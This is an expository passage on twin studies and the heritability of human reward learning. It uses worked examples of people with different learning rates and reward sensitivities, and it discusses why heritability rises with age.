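Twin evidence on learning from reward is also limited. Ryan Bogdan and Diego Pizzagalli (2009) gave 35 pairs of twins a task in which correct answers earned money more often for one of two similar pictures. The twins came to favour that picture, and the strength of this bias had an estimated heritability of 0.46, but with so few pairs the true figure could be very different.

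### Tasks that give different answers on different days

Even large samples are of limited use if a person's score changes from one session to the next. In 2019 Zeynep Enkavi and colleagues gave 150 people a large set of self-control measures twice, several months apart. The typical correlation between the two sessions was 0.67 for questionnaires but only 0.31 for behavioural tasks.

The twin model counts measurement error as part of E, the nonshared environment, so unreliable tasks lower the heritability estimate. If half of the stable differences between people in a learning rate were genetic and the task had a reliability of 0.31, a twin study would find a heritability of about 0.5 × 0.31, or 0.16. A low estimate for a learning parameter is therefore weak evidence that genes don't affect it.

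Some parameters are more reliable. In 2023 Anahit Mkrtchian and colleagues tested 50 people twice, two weeks apart. Reliability was good to excellent for measures of aversion to risk and loss from a gambling task, and fair to good for measures of learning from reward and punishment. But two weeks is short compared with the years over which values form.

### Two people at the same dance

A modest difference in one learning parameter can lead to quite different habits. Suppose Ida and Emil both start going to a weekly dance. For both, a good evening there is worth 10, a bad one −5, and an evening at home 0. Two dances in three are good. Both have a learning rate of 0.3 when an evening goes better than expected. When it goes worse, Ida's rate is still 0.3 but Emil's is 0.7. Each keeps going as long as the learned value of the dance is at least zero.

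| Evening | Outcome | Ida's value afterwards | Emil's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Bad | 0.6 | −2.6 |
| 3 | Good | 3.4 | −2.6 (at home) |
| 4 | Good | 5.4 | −2.6 (at home) |
| 5 | Bad | 2.3 | −2.6 (at home) |
| 6 | Good | 4.6 | −2.6 (at home) |

Ida becomes a regular. Emil takes up something he can do at home and never goes back, even if his learning rate later falls to match hers.

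Suppose instead that a friend dragged Emil along every week. With one learning rate for all outcomes, as in the simple rule, he would eventually value the dance as much as Ida does. With two rates, his value would hover around 1.9 for as long as he kept overreacting to bad evenings, while Ida's would settle around 5, the true average. A difference in sensitivity to losses can therefore affect how much someone ends up valuing an activity, as well as how fast they learn.

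Luck also matters. If Ida had an identical twin whose first evening was bad, the twin's value would drop to −1.5 and she would stop going too. A twin study would attribute the sisters' difference to E, even though their genes helped determine how much one bad evening mattered.

### Heritability that rises with age

Miller also argues from the heritability of intelligence, which rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He says that if genes only set up some crude reward circuits before birth and experience did the rest, genetic differences should matter less as people accumulate experience.

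Byrnes replied that a reward-based account predicts the rise. He imagines a girl, Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. In a sheltered childhood she never hears any, so she can't hold them. As an adult she meets more people, reads more, and eventually comes across them. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* he argues that people usually go on learning as changes of job, city and partner give them new things to try, rather than keeping for life the habits they learned at home. His reason is that the effects of parenting on personality tend to fade, though he accepts that regional accents and some childhood phobias can last.

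Studies of values give his reply some support. Hatemi and colleagues (2009) found that differences in political attitudes among children and adolescents were associated with family and other surroundings. A sizeable genetic influence appeared only in the early twenties, among people who had left their parents' home. Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked adult male twins how religious they were now and had been while growing up. Genes accounted for 12% of the differences in childhood and 44% in adulthood, although the men may have remembered their childhood inaccurately.

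These results are good evidence that parents don't permanently fix a child's politics or religion. They are weak evidence that reward is the cause, because a young adult who inherits strong curiosity, or a tendency to notice threats, will also choose different company after leaving home and learn different things from it. The rise does count against an inherited difference in learning speed as the only cause, since slow learners should gradually catch up.

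Heritability may rise without any increase in the variation that genes contribute. It is the genetic share of total variation, so it goes up when other influences shrink. Suppose genes contribute 2 units of variation, family surroundings 4 and everything else 4, for a heritability of 20%. If the family's influence disappears when people leave home, heritability becomes 2/6, or 33%.

Heritability does not always rise with age. Willems and colleagues found no change with age for self-control, and a review of personality that Miller cites, covering 21,057 sibling pairs, found a slight decline. Neither Miller's argument nor Byrnes's reply can therefore rely on a general law about age.

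### Telling reward from learning

Suppose a third person, Vera, learns at a rate of 0.3 from every surprise, as Ida does, but finds bad evenings much more painful, at −14.2. After one good evening and one bad one, her value for the dance is −2.2, and she stays at home like Emil. If a friend made her go every week, her value would hover around 1.9, like his. Vera differs from Ida in her reward function, while Emil differs from Ida only in how he learns, but we couldn't tell this from Vera's and Emil's habits or their average liking for the dance.

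We could tell Emil and Vera apart by removing learning from the choice. If we told both that the next dance would certainly be bad and offered a reward for going anyway, Emil should accept anything worth more than 5, while Vera should accept only a reward worth more than 14.2. A long run of bad evenings would also distinguish them, because Emil's value can never fall below −5 and Vera's would keep falling towards −14.2.

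Short experiments often can't distinguish a difference in learning rate from a difference in reward. The first time something good happens, the learned value rises by the learning rate times the reward, so a rate of 0.2 with a reward of 10 produces the same increase of 2 as a rate of 0.4 with a reward of 5. Only after more trials does it become clear that one learned value is approaching 10 and the other 5. Govoni and colleagues add that most models reduce each option to its average value. A learner that tracks the whole range of outcomes can give more weight to the better or the worse ones, so people with the same rewards can differ in this way too. Their paper is a research proposal and has no genetic data.

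With enough trials, it seems possible to separate the response to reward from the learning rate. In 2013 Quentin Huys and colleagues fitted learning models to 392 sessions of the same task that Bogdan and Pizzagalli had given to twins. Depression and a reduced capacity for pleasure were mainly associated with a weaker response to reward, while a low dose of a drug that acts on dopamine receptors mainly changed the learning rate.

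A twin study could use the same approach on a much larger scale. Every twin would receive the same sequence of good and bad outcomes, so that nobody could avoid an option after a poor start. The twins would also choose between outcomes that the researchers described to them. Repeating the tests would show how much of each score was noise. The researchers could then follow the twins for some years and check whether the genetic differences in their habits, such as how often they went out, overlapped more with their choices between described outcomes or with their learning rates. More overlap with the choices would favour an explanation based on reward, while more overlap with learning rates would favour one based on learning.
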